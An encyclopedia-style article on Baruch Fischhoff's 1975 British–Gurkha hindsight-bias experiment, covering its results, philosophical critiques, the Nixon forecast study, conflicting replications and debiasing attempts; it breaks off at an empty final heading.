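# Fischhoff's British–Gurkha war experiment and hindsight bias in risk judgment

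## What did the British–Gurkha experiment do, and what did it find?

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the British–Gurkha experiment in 1975. Students in Israel read a short account of a war that the British began in Nepal in 1814, then estimated how probable each of four possible endings had been. Students who weren't told the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%. Those whose account included one extra sentence, reporting that the British had won, gave it an average of 57.2%.

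Psychologists now classify this gap as hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was beforehand. In the original paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff used the term "creeping determinism" for the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable.

The word "creeping" distinguishes creeping determinism from philosophical determinism, the conscious belief that whatever happens has to happen. Fischhoff (1974), in *Hindsight*, a plain-language report on the same research, illustrated the difference with a prison escape. Carl Bowles, serving a life sentence in Oregon, received an overnight pass in the spring of 1974 and fled. A philosophical determinist can insist that Bowles was bound to escape, yet still be surprised and deny that the warden could have foreseen it. A creeping determinist need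 not hold any theory of inevitability, but once Bowles has gone, sees the escape as something that was going to happen.

The 1975 paper opened a research field. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 150 articles and chapters on the subject. Much of the interest is practical. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, point to negligence, product liability and medical malpractice, where a court has to judge a decision after learning how badly it turned out. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the original study and two failures.

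### Where the idea came from

Fischhoff did the work as a doctoral student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Fischhoff's curriculum vitae lists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman as advisers. They were then studying the rules of thumb people use to estimate probabilities and the errors those rules produce.

The prompt came from outside that programme, in the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl's widely cited essay *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences* (1973). Meehl described the bad reasoning that had driven him away from meetings about patients. One of his complaints was that clinicians, on hearing how a case had ended, felt they had known it all along. Fischhoff came across the essay in a Hebrew University seminar, according to Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment*. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) adds that Fischhoff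 at once connected it with politics, where events look far more inevitable afterwards than they did before. Fischhoff's dissertation followed in May 1974.

Historians had noticed the same thing. Fischhoff quotes Georges Florovsky, who thought that looking back in itself makes events seem inevitable, and R. H. Tawney, who accused historians of making an existing order look inevitable by playing up the forces that won. In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to a later collection of papers, Fischhoff recalls that Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor was also a strong influence. Wohlstetter argued that the signals of the Japanese attack were clear afterwards but had been obscure and open to conflicting readings when they arrived.

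All of this evidence was anecdotal, and much of it came from cases where people had a motive to look wise or to find someone to blame. Fischhoff wanted a case in which nobody had anything at stake and he could measure the size of the effect.

### The passage and the question

The Gurkha passage, about 150 words long, came from E. L. Woodward's history *The Age of Reform*. (Fischhoff spells the name "Gurka".) The students read it as ordinary prose, but Fischhoff divided it into twelve facts for the analysis. Woodward begins with the serious wars that followed Hastings's arrival as governor-general of India, and with raids by Gurkhas from Nepal on the northern frontier of Bengal. An attempt to stop the raids by exchanging land had failed, and Hastings decided to deal with the Gurkhas once and for all. The campaign began in November 1814 and was not glorious. The Gurkhas numbered only some 12,000,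 but they were brave and the territory suited their tactics. The older British commanders knew only the warfare of the plains. In the mountains they had trouble even finding the enemy, troops and animals suffered from heat and cold, and the officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One commander, Ochterlony, avoided these minor defeats.

There the passage stops. The British won, but a reader could build a tolerable story from those twelve facts towards almost any ending.

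Fischhoff offered four possible outcomes: British victory, Gurkha victory, a military stalemate with no peace settlement, and a stalemate with one. He randomly assigned each student to one of five groups. The Before group read only the passage. Each of the four After groups also read a different ending, presented as the true one, so three of these groups read a false ending. Had Fischhoff reported only the real ending, a sceptic could have argued that some students half-remembered the war, or that careful readers of Woodward can work out who won. Neither argument explains why students who read that the Gurkhas had won found a Gurkha victory more probable.

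All five groups then estimated the probability of each of the four outcomes "in the light of the information appearing in the passage", with the four figures adding up to 100%. On the next page, they rated each of the twelve facts on a seven-point scale for how relevant or important it had been in determining the outcome.

The Gurkha war was one of four events Fischhoff used. Another was a near-riot in Atlanta in July 1967, taken from the Kerner Commission's report on civil disorders in the United States. The other two were therapy cases from the psychologist Albert Ellis, about patients called Mrs Dewar and George. Fischhoff looked for events familiar enough for students to reason about but obscure enough that nobody would know the real outcome and recognize a false one. The events also had to be in the past so that there was a "true" outcome to report. The Before group therefore knew they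 were judging something already over, and might have behaved partly like people in hindsight. However, in five separate experiments, Fischhoff found that whether possible outcomes were set in the past or the future made no difference to how likely people thought they were.

### How far the estimates moved

The table shows the average probabilities given by the English-speaking students who read the Gurkha passage, in groups of 20. Bold figures are the probabilities each After group gave to the ending it had read.

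| Ending added to the passage | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no peace | Stalemate, peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Before group) | 33.8% | 21.3% | 32.3% | 12.3% |
| British victory | **57.2%** | 14.3% | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| Gurkha victory | 30.3% | **38.4%** | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| Stalemate, no peace | 25.7% | 17.0% | **48.0%** | 9.9% |
| Stalemate, peace | 33.0% | 15.8% | 24.3% | **27.0%** |

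Each bold figure is higher than the Before figure at the top of its column. The increases are 23.4 percentage points for a British victory, 17.1 for a Gurkha victory, 15.7 for a stalemate without peace and 14.7 for a stalemate with peace. But students in the bottom row were far from seeing the outcome as inevitable. They believed that the war had ended in a stalemate with a peace settlement, yet still thought a British victory had been more likely, by 33.0% to 27.0%.

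Percentage points are a crude measure here, because going from 12% to 27% is a bigger change of mind than going from 42% to 57%. Fischhoff therefore also used odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. For a British victory, the Before figure of 33.8% gives odds of 0.338/0.662, or 0.51, and the After figure of 57.2% gives odds of 0.572/0.428, or 1.34. So the added sentence multiplied the average student's odds on a British victory by about 2.6 (1.34/0.51).

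Across all the events and outcomes, this ratio ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 and averaged 1.96. Fischhoff wrote in 1975 that reporting an outcome approximately doubles its perceived likelihood, which is slightly imprecise because the odds double, not the probability. Doubling odds of 0.51 raises a student's estimate from 33.8% to about 50%, whereas doubling the probability would raise it to about 68%.

Fischhoff also found that the ratio tended to be larger for endings that the Before group had thought unlikely (a rank correlation of −0.435), and concluded that more surprising reports shift people more. The highest ratio, 3.5, was for an ending of the Atlanta story that went from 11.2% to 30.6%. Some of the correlation would arise by chance, though, because the Before odds are the denominator of every ratio. If a Before group happens to guess low on an ending, the prior odds will be low and the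 ratio will be high.

### The result over all four events

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times. Two sets of students read the Gurkha passage, two read the Atlanta passage, and the other two runs used the therapy cases. Each run had four possible endings, which gave 24 comparisons between a Before group and an After group. In all 24, the After group gave its reported ending a higher average probability than the Before group did, and 22 of the differences were statistically significant when tested individually. The increases ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8.

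The jump from 33.8% to 57.2% is the largest of the 24, so quoting it alone exaggerates the usual effect.

To save space, Fischhoff printed full figures for only four of the six runs. He described the patterns in the other two, the Hebrew-speaking readers of the Gurkha passage and one of the Atlanta classes, as similar. The sixteen printed rises average 13.5 points. If the overall figure of 10.8 is a plain average of all 24 rises, the eight unprinted ones must average only about 5.4. The shift in those two classes was then in the same direction but less than half as large on average, and Fischhoff doesn't explain the difference.

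The 24 comparisons, all of which showed a rise, are less independent than the count suggests. About 370 students supplied all of them, nearly half of those students judged two different events, and the four After groups in each run share a single Before group. Sharing a Before group is less of a problem than it might seem, because each student's four probabilities must sum to 100, so the group's average over the four endings is always 25%. An unusual Before group can exaggerate the rise for one ending only by shrinking the rise for another, so it cannot create a rise for all four.

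The effect was common but not universal. Slightly over 70% of After students gave their reported ending a higher probability than the Before group's average, when roughly half would be expected to do so if the report made no difference. Only 2.1% of After students put the reported ending at 100%, and no Before student gave any ending that probability. After students gave unreported endings a 0% chance in 11.5% of cases, compared with 8.0% for the Before groups. One student, whose answer Fischhoff quotes as typical, gave the Gurkhas a 70% chance of winning and added that the British might still have won.

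### Which facts seemed to matter

The relevance ratings also varied with the outcome students had read. Fischhoff reported these ratings for the Hebrew-speaking students who read the Gurkha passage. The Before group gave the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses a relevance rating of 4.28 out of 7. Students who had read of a British victory rated it 5.78, and those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. The two stalemate groups rated it 4.89 with a peace settlement and 4.50 without one.

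The reverses look like the lesson that turned the campaign around if the British won, but the late-learned caution hardly matters if they lost. Nearly all of the change in ratings, however, came from students who had read of a British victory. Fischhoff describes the fact as "rather irrelevant" to students who had read of a Gurkha victory, but their rating of 4.11 is close to the middle of the scale and only 0.17 below the Before group's.

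The ratings of other facts are harder to explain. The Before group rated the small size of the Gurkha force the most relevant fact, at 6.00. Among students who had read that the British won, its rating fell to 4.44, although being outnumbered would help explain a Gurkha defeat. In the 1974 report, Fischhoff uses the heat and cold as his example and writes that students who had read of a Gurkha victory gave this fact the greatest relevance. In the ratings printed in 1975, the British-victory group rated it slightly higher than the Gurkha-victory group did, at 5.33 against 5.22. Perhaps the example came from the English-speaking students, whose ratings Fischhoff did not print. With fewer than twenty people in a group, ratings of single facts will vary by chance, so it would be unwise to rely on any one of them.

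The statistical evidence comes instead from the whole pattern. For each of the six runs, Fischhoff tested whether the ranking of the facts depended on which ending a group had read, and each time it did. Because the groups differed in size, he ran every analysis three times, duplicating some answers at random, deleting some, or doing a bit of both, and the results agreed. Knowing an ending made some facts seem more relevant and others less, but it did not make the facts seem more relevant in general.

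In the two runs where Fischhoff asked students what they had relied on, After students reported using the passage less and general knowledge more than Before students did. One woman who had read that the Gurkhas won supported her estimate by pointing out that the British had also lost to the United States in the War of 1812. Others cited Vietnam or the state of the Middle East at the time, whichever ending they had read.

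Fischhoff thought the ratings offered a clue to how people were thinking, and in 1974 described two possibilities. People may first feel that the reported ending was inevitable and then rearrange the facts to agree with that feeling. Or they may fit the ending into what they know as soon as they hear it, which changes what the facts mean to them and makes the ending seem to follow. Fischhoff allowed that both might happen. The two cannot be told apart from the ratings, because the students gave their probabilities and their ratings in one sitting.

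### Who took part, and what they were asked

The subjects were students at two Israeli universities, the Hebrew University and the University of the Negev in Beer Sheba. Fischhoff recruited the 100 English speakers individually on the Jerusalem campus, and the rest took part as whole classes. Groups in the printed results had between 13 and 20 members. None of the subjects was a historian, a soldier or a therapist, and none would be held accountable for a wrong estimate. Four short texts are a small sample of the events that people look back on. The published tables give averages without a measure of how much individual answers varied, so a reader cannot tell from them how large the effect was relative to the usual variation between students.

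The wording of the question also matters, because students were asked to judge in the light of the information in the passage, and the reported ending was the passage's last sentence. A literal-minded student could reasonably have counted the ending as part of that information. *Scientific American* describes the subjects as answering on the assumption that the conclusion was not yet known, but Experiment 1 contained no such instruction. Fischhoff added it in Experiment 2, and in Experiment 3 he had students guess the answers of others who did not know the ending. These additions are relevant because, in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff describes the bias as arising when people fail to realise how much an event has changed their view of the world. The rise from 33.8% to 57.2% cannot show whether the students realised this.

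## Could people set the outcome aside, and was their judgment mistaken?

Reading that the British had won made students think a British victory more probable. That alone was not a mistake, because an outcome can be evidence of how likely it was. Fischhoff conceded this in 1975 with the example of a judge who has seen four wars just like the one in the passage. The Gurkhas won two of them, so the judge gives them a 50% chance. Fischhoff accepts that when the judge learns of another Gurkha victory, the estimate may properly rise. A simple tally would put it at three wins in five, or 60%.

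Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) made the same concession in *I Knew It Would Happen*, using the example of an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. If four draws with replacement produce two balls of each colour and the fifth ball is blue, blue should seem more likely than it did before the fifth draw.

With an urn, one can calculate how far the estimate should move and count any larger move as an error. The Gurkha war happened only once, so nobody can do the same calculation for it. Fischhoff gave the example of a thermonuclear war in the 1960s. If someone claims that the chance of one was 7%, or 98.6%, no one can prove the claim wrong. Because no such war happened, the only estimate that can be ruled out is 100%.

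Fischhoff suspected that most of the rise was unjustified, but Experiment 1 couldn't show it. He therefore tested whether people who know the outcome can work out what they would have thought without knowing it.

### Asking students to ignore the ending

In Experiment 2, 80 members of an introductory statistics class at the University of the Negev read all four passages, each with one of its endings attached. They had to "answer as you would have had you not known what happened". If they could do this, their answers would be roughly the same as those of the Before groups in Experiment 1, and if they couldn't, they would answer like the After groups.

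The students in Experiment 2 answered much more like the After groups than the Before group. They gave 13 of the 16 reported endings a higher average probability than the Before group had. The mean difference was 9.2 points, which Fischhoff found was not significantly smaller than the 10.8 points in Experiment 1. Of their 184 average relevance ratings, 128 differed from the Before group's in the same direction as the After groups' ratings had, compared with about 92 expected by chance. Students who were trying to disregard a British victory still thought they would have seen the importance of the caution that the officers learned late.

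In Experiment 3, Fischhoff asked 94 students in an intermediate statistics class to guess how students elsewhere, who did not know the endings, had answered. Some of the 94 read no ending themselves and served as the comparison group. Those who had read an ending guessed a higher probability for it than the comparison group did in 14 of 16 cases. Fischhoff gives the mean difference as 8.7 points, but the printed figures average 8.3, or 8.7 if one ignores the minus signs on the two decreases. The students seem to have guessed by imagining their own reactions. The guesses of those who had read no ending differed from the real Before answers by only 3.5 points on average.

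The instruction to ignore the outcome made little difference across the four events taken together, but it seems to have made a large difference for the Gurkha passage. The table shows how many percentage points each reported ending gained over its comparison group.

| Reported ending | Experiment 1: judge from the passage | Experiment 2: ignore the ending | Experiment 3: guess what others said |
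|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | +23.4 | +0.4 | +13.0 |
| Gurkha victory | +17.1 | −1.8 | +18.1 |
| Stalemate, no peace | +15.7 | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Stalemate, peace | +14.7 | +8.8 | +6.7 |
| Gurkha average | +17.7 | +1.2 | +8.7 |
| Average over all events, as Fischhoff reported it | +10.8 | +9.2 | +8.7 |

Students who were trying to ignore a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8%, compared with 29.4% in the Before group. In Experiment 2, probability estimates for the other three events rose by an average of 11.8 points, ten times the rise for the Gurkha event.

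Fischhoff saw no apparent reason for the weak Gurkha result "other than sampling error". Experiment 3 gives this some support, because a different event produced the weak result. The Gurkha effect returned to an ordinary size, while the effect for Mrs Dewar, one of the therapy patients, dropped from 13.2 points to 3.7.

Hebrew speakers may also have shifted less in the first place, which would have left the ignore instruction less to remove. Experiment 2 was in Hebrew, so Fischhoff compared its Gurkha answers with those of the Hebrew-speaking Before group, but he did not print the matching After figures. The low average for the two unprinted classes of Experiment 1 is a hint that the shift was smaller. In any case, the jump in Experiment 1 poorly illustrates the claim that people can't ignore an ending, since nobody had asked those students to try.

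### Unable, or not trying?

Fischhoff's preferred explanation was assimilation, in which people fit an ending into what they know as soon as they hear it, and the other endings become harder to imagine. Because this takes no effort, people don't notice that their view has changed, so they have little idea what to undo.

He also considered two alternatives. People may reason backwards from the ending to the situation, much as someone who solves a maze from the exit never sees the wrong turnings. Or they may start by giving the reported ending 100% and then adjust down by too little. The experiments do not distinguish between these accounts, since all three predict that the reported ending will be rated more likely. But starting from 100% fits some of the figures awkwardly. Students who read of a stalemate with peace gave it 27.0% on average, so they would have had to adjust down by 73 points.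 Fischhoff favoured assimilation because it best explains why people underestimate the effect.

All of this assumes that the students tried to ignore the outcome. In *Intentionally Biased* (2019), Dietvorst and Simonsohn doubt that people in such experiments try. They gave participants a version of the Gurkha question with its answer and asked whether knowing the answer would help them predict what uninformed people had said. According to Chicago Booth Review's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know* (2019), 73% thought it would. In a later study, Dietvorst and Simonsohn asked people beforehand whether they would use a correct answer if they had one, then gave it to a random subset. Only those who had said they would use it showed hindsight bias.

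This is a more serious problem for Experiment 3 than for Experiment 2. In Experiment 3, people guessed what others had said, and they may sensibly have treated the actual outcome as a clue, because people are right more often than chance. Experiment 2 directly asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, so it is less obvious why anyone would use it on purpose.

Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found that people can set an outcome aside, but the researchers doubt that people use it deliberately. Their 90 participants judged short scenarios with two possible outcomes, such as whether a chemical would strengthen or weaken a hurricane. When the page stated the actual outcome, participants gave it an average probability of 58.9%, despite instructions to answer as if they didn't know. When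 the same people then saw the same scenario with the outcome removed, their average fell to 49.2%. People who had never seen the outcome gave it 49.8%.

So participants who knew the outcome could still give answers that looked like foresight. Salmen and colleagues suggest that people respond to what the question seems to call for, and that they take a prominently displayed outcome as something they should use. Participants were also poor at telling which of their answers resembled hindsight, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate choice. But they had just read an explanation of hindsight bias, and they answered the same question twice within a few minutes, so some may have guessed that the researchers expected a lower number the second time. Those participants would have known which way to correct without necessarily recovering their earlier view.

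### The case that hindsight bias is rational

The philosopher Brian Hedden took the concession about evidence much further. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, he argues that even an ideally rational person would often raise their estimate after learning an outcome. By "hindsight bias" he means giving a higher estimate of how strongly the earlier evidence supported an outcome once one knows that it happened. Unlike the definition psychologists use, his does not assume that the higher estimate is too high.

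Part of Hedden's argument is about evidence the person judging hasn't seen. Suppose a juror must decide whether a railway company should have expected a derailment. The juror reads a briefing, but long-serving employees had seen things that no briefing can convey. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so the derailment itself suggests that what the employees saw pointed to danger.

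Hedden also argues that an outcome can be informative to someone who has all the evidence but is unsure what it supports. He imagines a person who has data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has half forgotten a statistical formula. One version of the formula gives an exposed patient a 99.9% chance of the cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. The person can't tell which version is right, so they estimate the chance at 50%. If the patient then develops the cancer, the person's confidence in the first version should rise from 50% to 99.9% under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

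The point about unseen evidence does little to defend the judgments of Fischhoff's students, who had to judge from the passage and had all of it in front of them. Doubt about what the evidence supports is much more relevant. Nobody knows exactly how strongly Woodward's twelve facts favour the British, and a student who believes the British won has learned something about that. This applies even though most of the endings were false, because the students had no reason to suspect it.

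The following calculation, which is this reference's own, shows how much doubt would justify the shift that Fischhoff found, from 34% to 57%. Suppose a student thinks the facts make a British victory either 24% or 44% likely and considers the two figures equally plausible, so the estimate is 34%. A British victory is more probable under the higher figure, in the ratio 44 to 24, so learning of one should raise the estimate to about 37%. To justify a rise to 57%, the two figures would have to be 6% and 62%. In general, the justified rise equals the variance of the possible values divided by their average.

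That is a lot of doubt, but perhaps not absurd after reading 150 words about an unfamiliar war. Fischhoff did not ask the students how unsure they were, so we cannot tell from their averages whether they shifted their estimates too far. Hedden accepts that people may do so. Hughes's main reservation in *Evidence and Bias* is that, even if Hedden's arguments succeed, people may systematically overestimate how much evidence an outcome provides.

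In a direct reply to Hedden, *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias* (2024), the philosopher Mikkel Gerken agrees that outcomes can be evidence, but argues that psychologists often recognise this already and design their studies with it in mind. He holds that ample evidence of a real bias remains. The early papers largely support Gerken's point. Fischhoff had described the judge of the four wars 44 years before Hedden wrote, and he went on to Experiment 2 because Experiment 1 could not answer the objection. Hedden's argument is still a good reason not to treat the rise in Experiment 1 as an error in itself.

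### A consistency check on the estimates

Whatever the right size of the shift in Experiment 1, rational judges cannot expect, on balance, that news will push their estimate up. A judge's original estimate should equal the average of the estimates they would give after each possible ending, weighted by how probable they thought each ending was beforehand.

Fischhoff did not run this check, and the arithmetic is again this reference's own. For a British victory, using the averages from the Gurkha table in Experiment 1, it is:

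0.338 × 57.2 + 0.213 × 30.3 + 0.323 × 25.7 + 0.123 × 33.0 ≈ 38

The four endings come to about 38%, 20%, 28% and 13%, against Before figures of 33.8%, 21.3%, 32.3% and 12.3%. The largest gaps are a little over four points. If individual students' estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, gaps of about five points would not be unusual in groups of 20. Both therapy cases also come within four points of the Before figures. The gaps are larger for the Atlanta passage, where one ending falls from 43.8% to about 36% and another rises from 14.2% to about 21%.

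The Gurkha estimates therefore show no clear inconsistency, but this test is weak. It checks whether the shifts balance, not whether they are the right size. A judge who gave every reported ending 100% would pass perfectly, as would one who ignored the endings. The test also treats the averages of five different groups as if they were one person's estimates.

### Misremembering one's own forecast

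A written forecast is a better test, because the number people recall can be checked against it. Fischhoff and Beyth collected such forecasts in 1972, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Students at the two Israeli universities gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the Americans and Soviets agreeing to a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to fill in the questionnaire again with the same numbers. Students who couldn't remember a number were to give the one they would have given at the time. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

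For events that they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The proportion was 67% after two weeks and 84% after several months, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. For events that had not happened, only 57% mostly made the opposite error of remembering lower probabilities than they had given, which is close to the proportion expected by chance.

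According to the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, an event that a student had originally put at 50% was remembered as roughly 73% if the student thought it had happened, and as roughly 39% if not. The students had had plenty of surprises, since they believed that 16% of the events they had originally given a 5% chance had happened. Yet they believed that hardly any of the events they remembered putting below 30% had happened.

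This study has weaknesses too, since only 53% of the original forecasters were in class for the second questionnaire and the researchers had to follow up with the others by post. But it involved no false endings, and the students were not estimating how strongly some evidence supported an outcome. The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico makes this distinction in *Finding Error* (2003), where he defends some uses of hindsight. He argues that an outcome can be good evidence of what other people knew, if they were in a position to know the risk and now cannot or will not fully say what they knew. He sees no such excuse for using the outcome to say what you yourself would have thought without it.

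In *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst extends Hedden's argument to one's own past opinions. He argues that people are often unsure exactly how confident they are, so a forecast of 75% may only roughly report what they think. If they also trust their judgment to track the truth, learning that the event happened should make them think they had been more confident than they supposed. Readers objected that a stated forecast is a fixed fact, and one compared the argument to seeing the answers to an exam and claiming to have "really" known them. Dorst replied that raising the estimate makes it less accurate only if the original number correctly reported what the person thought.

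That reply doesn't justify the answers of the students in the Nixon study, because Fischhoff and Beyth asked them for the numbers they had given, not for their true state of mind. A student who has forgotten a number can still reasonably use the outcome as a clue, since forecasts tend to be higher for things that happen. But if students used the clue well, they would guess too high for some of the events that happened and too low for others, and these errors would roughly cancel, though not exactly, because fifteen outcomes of one trip are not independent. Instead, most students guessed too high, as they would if they overestimated how well they had forecast.

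This kind of error makes it harder to learn from experience. Fischhoff and Beyth imagine a person who gave an event a 30% chance, was unprepared when it happened, and later remembers having said 50%. The person resolves to prepare for anything with a 50% chance, and is again unprepared when the next 30% event occurs.

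## Has the finding held up when repeated?

Many experiments since 1975 have found hindsight bias, but few have closely repeated Fischhoff's, and the two large attempts produced conflicting results. Both repeated Experiment 2, in which people who had been told how an event ended tried to answer as if they did not know. In the original, knowing the ending still raised the probability people gave it by an average of 9.2 percentage points.

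### One success and one failure

In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen, Kwan and colleagues found the effect again with 890 participants. The average effect size d was 0.60, where d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.60 means that about 73% of people who know an ending give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't.

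The failed replication came from Brazil. For *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) registered their plan in advance and tested 431 people. In their main tests, they found no difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the ending. When they pooled all the comparisons in an exploratory analysis, d was 0.12. By the same bell-curve calculation, only 55% of people who knew an ending would rate it above the other group's average, where 50% would mean no effect. They concluded that Fischhoff's experiment replicates poorly.

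They also looked for a link between hindsight bias and symptoms of depression. Earlier studies had found one when people recalled their own predictions about outcomes that mattered to them emotionally, but there was none with Fischhoff's neutral outcomes.

Seda and colleagues give the pooled result a confidence interval (the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.07 to 0.37. One of the numbers is probably a misprint, because the estimate normally lies near the centre of such an interval, and the centre of this one, 0.22, is not near the reported estimate. If the upper limit should be 0.17, the study found a very small effect that is distinguishable from zero. If the lower limit should be −0.13, the pooled data are compatible with no effect. Even the printed upper limit of 0.37 is well below the 0.60 that Chen and colleagues found.

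FORRT lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, but this is probably the same project as the one by Seda and colleagues. Both titles describe a replication of Fischhoff with depressive symptoms added. The sentence FORRT quotes from Pinto is also nearly identical to one in the abstract by Seda and colleagues, and both sentences put "p < 0.05" next to a null result, although that notation normally marks a significant one. Unless the data turn out to be separate, it is safer to count one success and one failure.

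### Why the results might differ

The Brazilian sample was large enough that bad luck is unlikely to explain the result. If Seda and colleagues divided their participants evenly among five groups, one without an ending and four with different endings, each group had about 86 people. A single comparison would then have roughly a 97% chance of detecting an effect of 0.60, but only about a 12% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12. So the main tests would probably have detected an effect of the size Chen and colleagues found, but could easily have missed a very small one.

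The team that successfully repeated the experiment has also published many failures, so it does not confirm whatever it tests. Its study belongs to a programme at the University of Hong Kong in which students repeat well-known experiments in psychology. In *HKU Registered Reports challenge* (2022), Feldman, who leads the programme, counted 55 successes, 10 mixed results and 15 failures among 80 projects. The team has also had forecasters bet on its results. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (2026), Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues report that bettors in prediction markets expected 70% of 28 replications to succeed, and 57% did.

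The participants probably differed in more than nationality. According to Feldman, the Hong Kong programme recruits local students and people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites that pay people to take part in studies. Paid participants may be more eager to give a "correct" answer, and so more willing to use the ending deliberately, as Dietvorst and Simonsohn suspect people do. Nobody has tested whether this explains the conflicting results.

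Inattention could also shrink the effect, since an ending can't influence someone who skimmed past it. But if the ending has an effect of 0.60 on people who notice it and none on the rest, about four in five Brazilian participants would have had to miss it for inattention alone to bring the average down to 0.12.

The choice of passage may matter more. In Fischhoff's Experiment 2, telling people how an event ended raised the probability they gave that ending far less for the Gurkha passage than for the other three events. A replication that gave more weight to one passage could therefore get a very different average. For the same reason, neither 0.60 nor 0.12 can be used as an estimate of the effect on the Gurkha passage.

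There is better experimental evidence that presentation affects the bias. Salmen and colleagues found a d of 0.36 when the outcome was on the page, and almost no bias when the same people saw the scenario again without the outcome. If the bias depends this much on what people think they are being asked, a translation or a change of layout might weaken it. Giving both questionnaires to people in both countries would test this directly.

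### An ending caused by bad weather

Other researchers have changed the Gurkha story to learn why an ending seems more likely once people know it. In *Hindsight and Causality*, Wasserman, Lempert and Hastie (1991) gave some readers a cause along with the ending. In one version, a freak downpour in the dry season changed the course of the fighting, while in another the winners owed their victory to disciplined troops.

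Readers who were told of the downpour showed no hindsight bias, while those who were told of the discipline showed about as much as readers who were told only the outcome.

This result is difficult to explain if people simply start from 100% and adjust down by too little, because both groups knew who had won and should have started from the same place. It fits better with assimilation, the explanation Fischhoff preferred. Discipline is easy to connect with the rest of the story, but a downpour could have helped either side, and nothing in the passage leads up to it. Perhaps readers who saw only the ending supplied their own cause, which would explain why adding discipline made no further difference.

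The downpour result also fits Hedden's argument that an outcome is evidence about what the earlier facts supported. If the British won because of a freak storm, their victory is little evidence that their position was strong beforehand, so a sensible reader would hardly change their estimate of how likely it was. The experiment therefore helps to show when people change their estimates, but it does not show whether they are wrong to do so.

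### Thinking of other ways the war could have gone

An outcome may seem inevitable because it is easy to explain, so thinking of reasons for a different outcome should reduce hindsight bias. Fischhoff recommended this in 1982, and several studies found that it reduced the bias without eliminating it. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) used the Gurkha passage to test whether trying to think of too many reasons could be counterproductive.

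They ran two experiments with American undergraduates. Some students read only the passage, while others also read that the British had won or that the Gurkhas had won. Most of those who read an ending then had to list either 2 or 10 ways the losing side could have won. No ending was a stalemate, and each student estimated the chances of one side only. The table gives the average estimates.

| What students estimated | No ending | Ending, no list | Ending, 2 thoughts | Ending, 10 thoughts |
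|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: chance of the side that reportedly lost | 55% | not tested | 45% | 24% |
| Experiment 2: chance of the side that reportedly won | 48% | 58% | 54% | 68% |

In both experiments, the students who had to think of 10 alternatives ended up more convinced by the reported ending than those who had to think of 2. In the second, they were also more convinced than students who knew the ending and had listed nothing, so the task meant to remove the bias had increased it.

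Sanna and colleagues attribute this to how hard the task felt. Students who struggled to think of 10 alternatives may have concluded that there were not many. In the second experiment, students asked for 10 produced 8.8 on average. The median difficulty rating, on a seven-point scale, was 6 for listing 10 thoughts and 3 for listing 2. Students who found the listing harder also tended to give the reported ending a higher probability (a correlation of 0.78).

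The idea came from an earlier experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, in which people who had to recall 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves less assertive than people who had to recall 6. The pattern reversed when participants could blame the difficulty on distracting music. This is good evidence that the feeling of difficulty matters, because people had still recalled the examples but no longer took the difficulty as a sign that they were unassertive.

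Sanna and colleagues did not repeat the music test with the Gurkha story, so their result has another possible explanation. A student's eighth idea for how the Gurkhas could have won is likely to be weaker than the first. Someone who has just written down several weak ideas might reasonably conclude that the Gurkhas had little chance, however easy or hard the ideas were to produce. The correlation with difficulty doesn't rule this out, because people who find the task hard probably also produce weaker ideas.

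The groups were small, with 17 to 21 students each, which matters most for the claim that a short list helps. In the second experiment, the students who listed 2 thoughts gave the reported winner a 54% chance. This was not significantly different from the 48% given by students who had read no ending, so Sanna and colleagues could say that the students who listed 2 thoughts showed no significant hindsight bias. But it was also not significantly different from the 58% given by students who had read an ending and listed nothing, so the experiment doesn't show whether listing 2 thoughts reduced the bias.

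The wording also makes the first experiment hard to interpret. Students who had read no ending estimated the probability that a side "will ultimately win the war", while those who had read an ending estimated the probability that the other side "could have won". A person can think that the Gurkhas could easily have won and still be unsure what probability to give.

The second experiment used a better question, asking students what they would have thought if they hadn't known who won, so it works as a small replication of Fischhoff's Experiment 2 on the Gurkha passage alone. Knowing the ending raised the probability students gave it by about 10 points, from 48% to 58%, while Fischhoff had found an average rise of only 1.2 points for this passage. That makes it less likely that the Gurkha story is immune to hindsight bias when people try to ignore the ending. But with about 20 students in each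 group, the data are compatible with a rise of anywhere from roughly 2 to 18 points.

### The wider record

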